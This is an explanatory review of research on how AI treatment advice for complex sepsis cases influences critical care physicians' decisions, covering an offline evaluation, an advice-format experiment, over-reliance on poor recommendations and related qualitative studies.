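*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether following AI advice leads to better decisions. The study's AI finds the 100 past cases most similar to each patient and sorts them into twelve treatment plans. Each plan combines one of four fluid options (no fluid, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics, which are drugs that remove fluid) with one of three vasopressor options (none, one, or several). The AI recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. If only ten of the 100 similar patients received a plan, one more death among those ten would raise the plan's estimated risk of death by ten percentage points.

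The researchers first used importance sampling to evaluate the AI on 6,928 patients whose records they had not used in training. They gave 15 points for a survival and −15 for a death, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. They classified a patient as complex if the patient met a criterion in at least a fifth of their four-hour steps.

| Patients | Number | AI's value minus clinicians' (95% interval) | Agreement on fluids | Agreement on vasopressors |
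|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | 67.6% | 90.5% |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems or test groups | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | 64.0% | 84.1% |
| Very different plausible plans | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| At least four plausible plans | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | 58.6% | 74.6% |
| SOFA score of 10 or more | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | 67.1% | 83.6% |

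If the overall advantage of 2.97 points came entirely from survival, it would mean at least ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. That is hard to believe for a policy that mostly agreed with the clinicians, and importance sampling is unreliable over stays that averaged about 30 steps.

The AI's advantage over clinicians was significantly smaller for patients with many abnormal results, or with very different plausible plans, than for other patients. In both groups, the interval for that advantage includes zero, so the results do not establish that the AI did worse than the clinicians. The AI also agreed with clinicians less often in all four complex groups, so it departed from their decisions more often in some of the cases where its advice was less reliable.

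### How the experiment defined the best decision

Sivaraman and colleagues then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make decisions about complex cases. Each physician decided on four to six of the six cases, choosing among 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours of care. One randomly chosen case came without advice. For the others, the researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

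Before the experiment, five experienced critical care physicians rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's advice. A plan counted as "best" if it had the highest score for its case, and each case had one to four such plans.

This definition measures agreement with experts. If the panel gave a low rating to an unusual AI recommendation that would have saved the patient, following it would count as a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether an AI can improve on expert judgement. In some cases the highest score was 5, so even the "best" plan was only somewhat likely to help. A physician who chose the second-best plan got no more credit than one who chose a harmful plan.

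| Advice | Physicians chose a best plan | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The AI recommended a best plan in only about two of the six cases (31.8%). Physicians with a single recommendation did much better than that, but so did physicians with no advice. It is more useful to compare these two groups with each other, and the difference between them (56.3% versus 47.1%) was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.08). Physicians with a single recommendation did make significantly better decisions than those given the list of options to avoid, but that difference was smaller and only just significant (*p* = 0.049) when the researchers used the full seven-point scale, as they had originally planned.

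### Moving part of the way

Physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 8.0% when they did not. In both conditions, about a third of decisions matched the AI on either fluids or vasopressors and were one step away on the other. More distant plans fell from about 59% of decisions without advice to 40% with it. Advice could therefore bring decisions closer to the AI's plan, even though most physicians would have chosen something quite different without it.

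When the recommendation was poor, the share of physicians choosing an adjacent plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though the increase could be due to chance. Adjacent plans were much more likely than distant ones to be among the best. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians reconsidered the case and adapted weak advice into better plans. Some physicians' comments support this. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the patient, and five of the seven had received a single recommendation.

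A simpler explanation is that physicians moved about one step towards the recommendation whether it was good or bad. Without advice, 48.7% chose plans adjacent to the good recommendations, but only 25.5% chose ones adjacent to the poor recommendations. One step would therefore take many physicians to a good recommendation but leave them next to a poor one. The increase in physicians choosing the exact recommendation did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which fits this explanation.

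Moving partway towards the AI's poor recommendation helped in these cases because a best plan was often next to the recommended one. But if a patient needs less fluid than the doctor planned and the AI recommends more, moving partway towards the AI makes the decision worse.

Over-reliance was clearer with the other formats. When the AI listed poor options to consider, the share of physicians choosing one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. These results suggest that offering a list of options does not necessarily protect against bad advice. Some physicians were frustrated when the listed options contradicted each other.

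### How other doctors' choices affect openness

Information about what other doctors did can also make physicians reconsider their plans. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive-care teams and asked 25 fellows (doctors in specialist training) to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. Some displays showed how often doctors had chosen a plan for similar patients.

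In four cases, fellows explicitly decided against their own plan after seeing that few doctors had chosen it. One who was considering stopping fluids and giving diuretics noticed that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for other ways to manage the excess fluid. For another patient, many fellows were deciding between fluids and vasopressors, and all those who saw that most doctors had not given vasopressors chose fluids. When the display showed no consensus, some fellows felt more comfortable choosing a plan while recognising that other plans were reasonable.

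Sometimes mentioning a treatment in the display was enough for fellows to consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 fellows who saw diuretics mentioned considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Of the six fellows who had no AI, one considered diuretics. But fellows rarely accepted a recommendation that conflicted with their first assessment, and only after something in the display had led them to a new explanation of the patient's condition.

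Showing other doctors' choices gives physicians a rough idea of how much support a treatment has in the records. It also tends to draw them towards common practice, whether that practice is good or bad. Three clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* worried that seeing this information would lead novices to repeat common errors. The effect may depend on how researchers present the information, since the chart of other doctors' doses in the 2023 experiment with 86 doctors had no significant effect. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* did not measure whether fellows' decisions improved.

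Participants in that study wanted the AI to confirm guidelines in routine cases and to offer new evidence in complex ones. Five clinicians who considered a sepsis scenario in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* had similar views. Doctors may therefore be most open to unusual advice in complex cases, where Sivaraman and colleagues found their AI less reliable.
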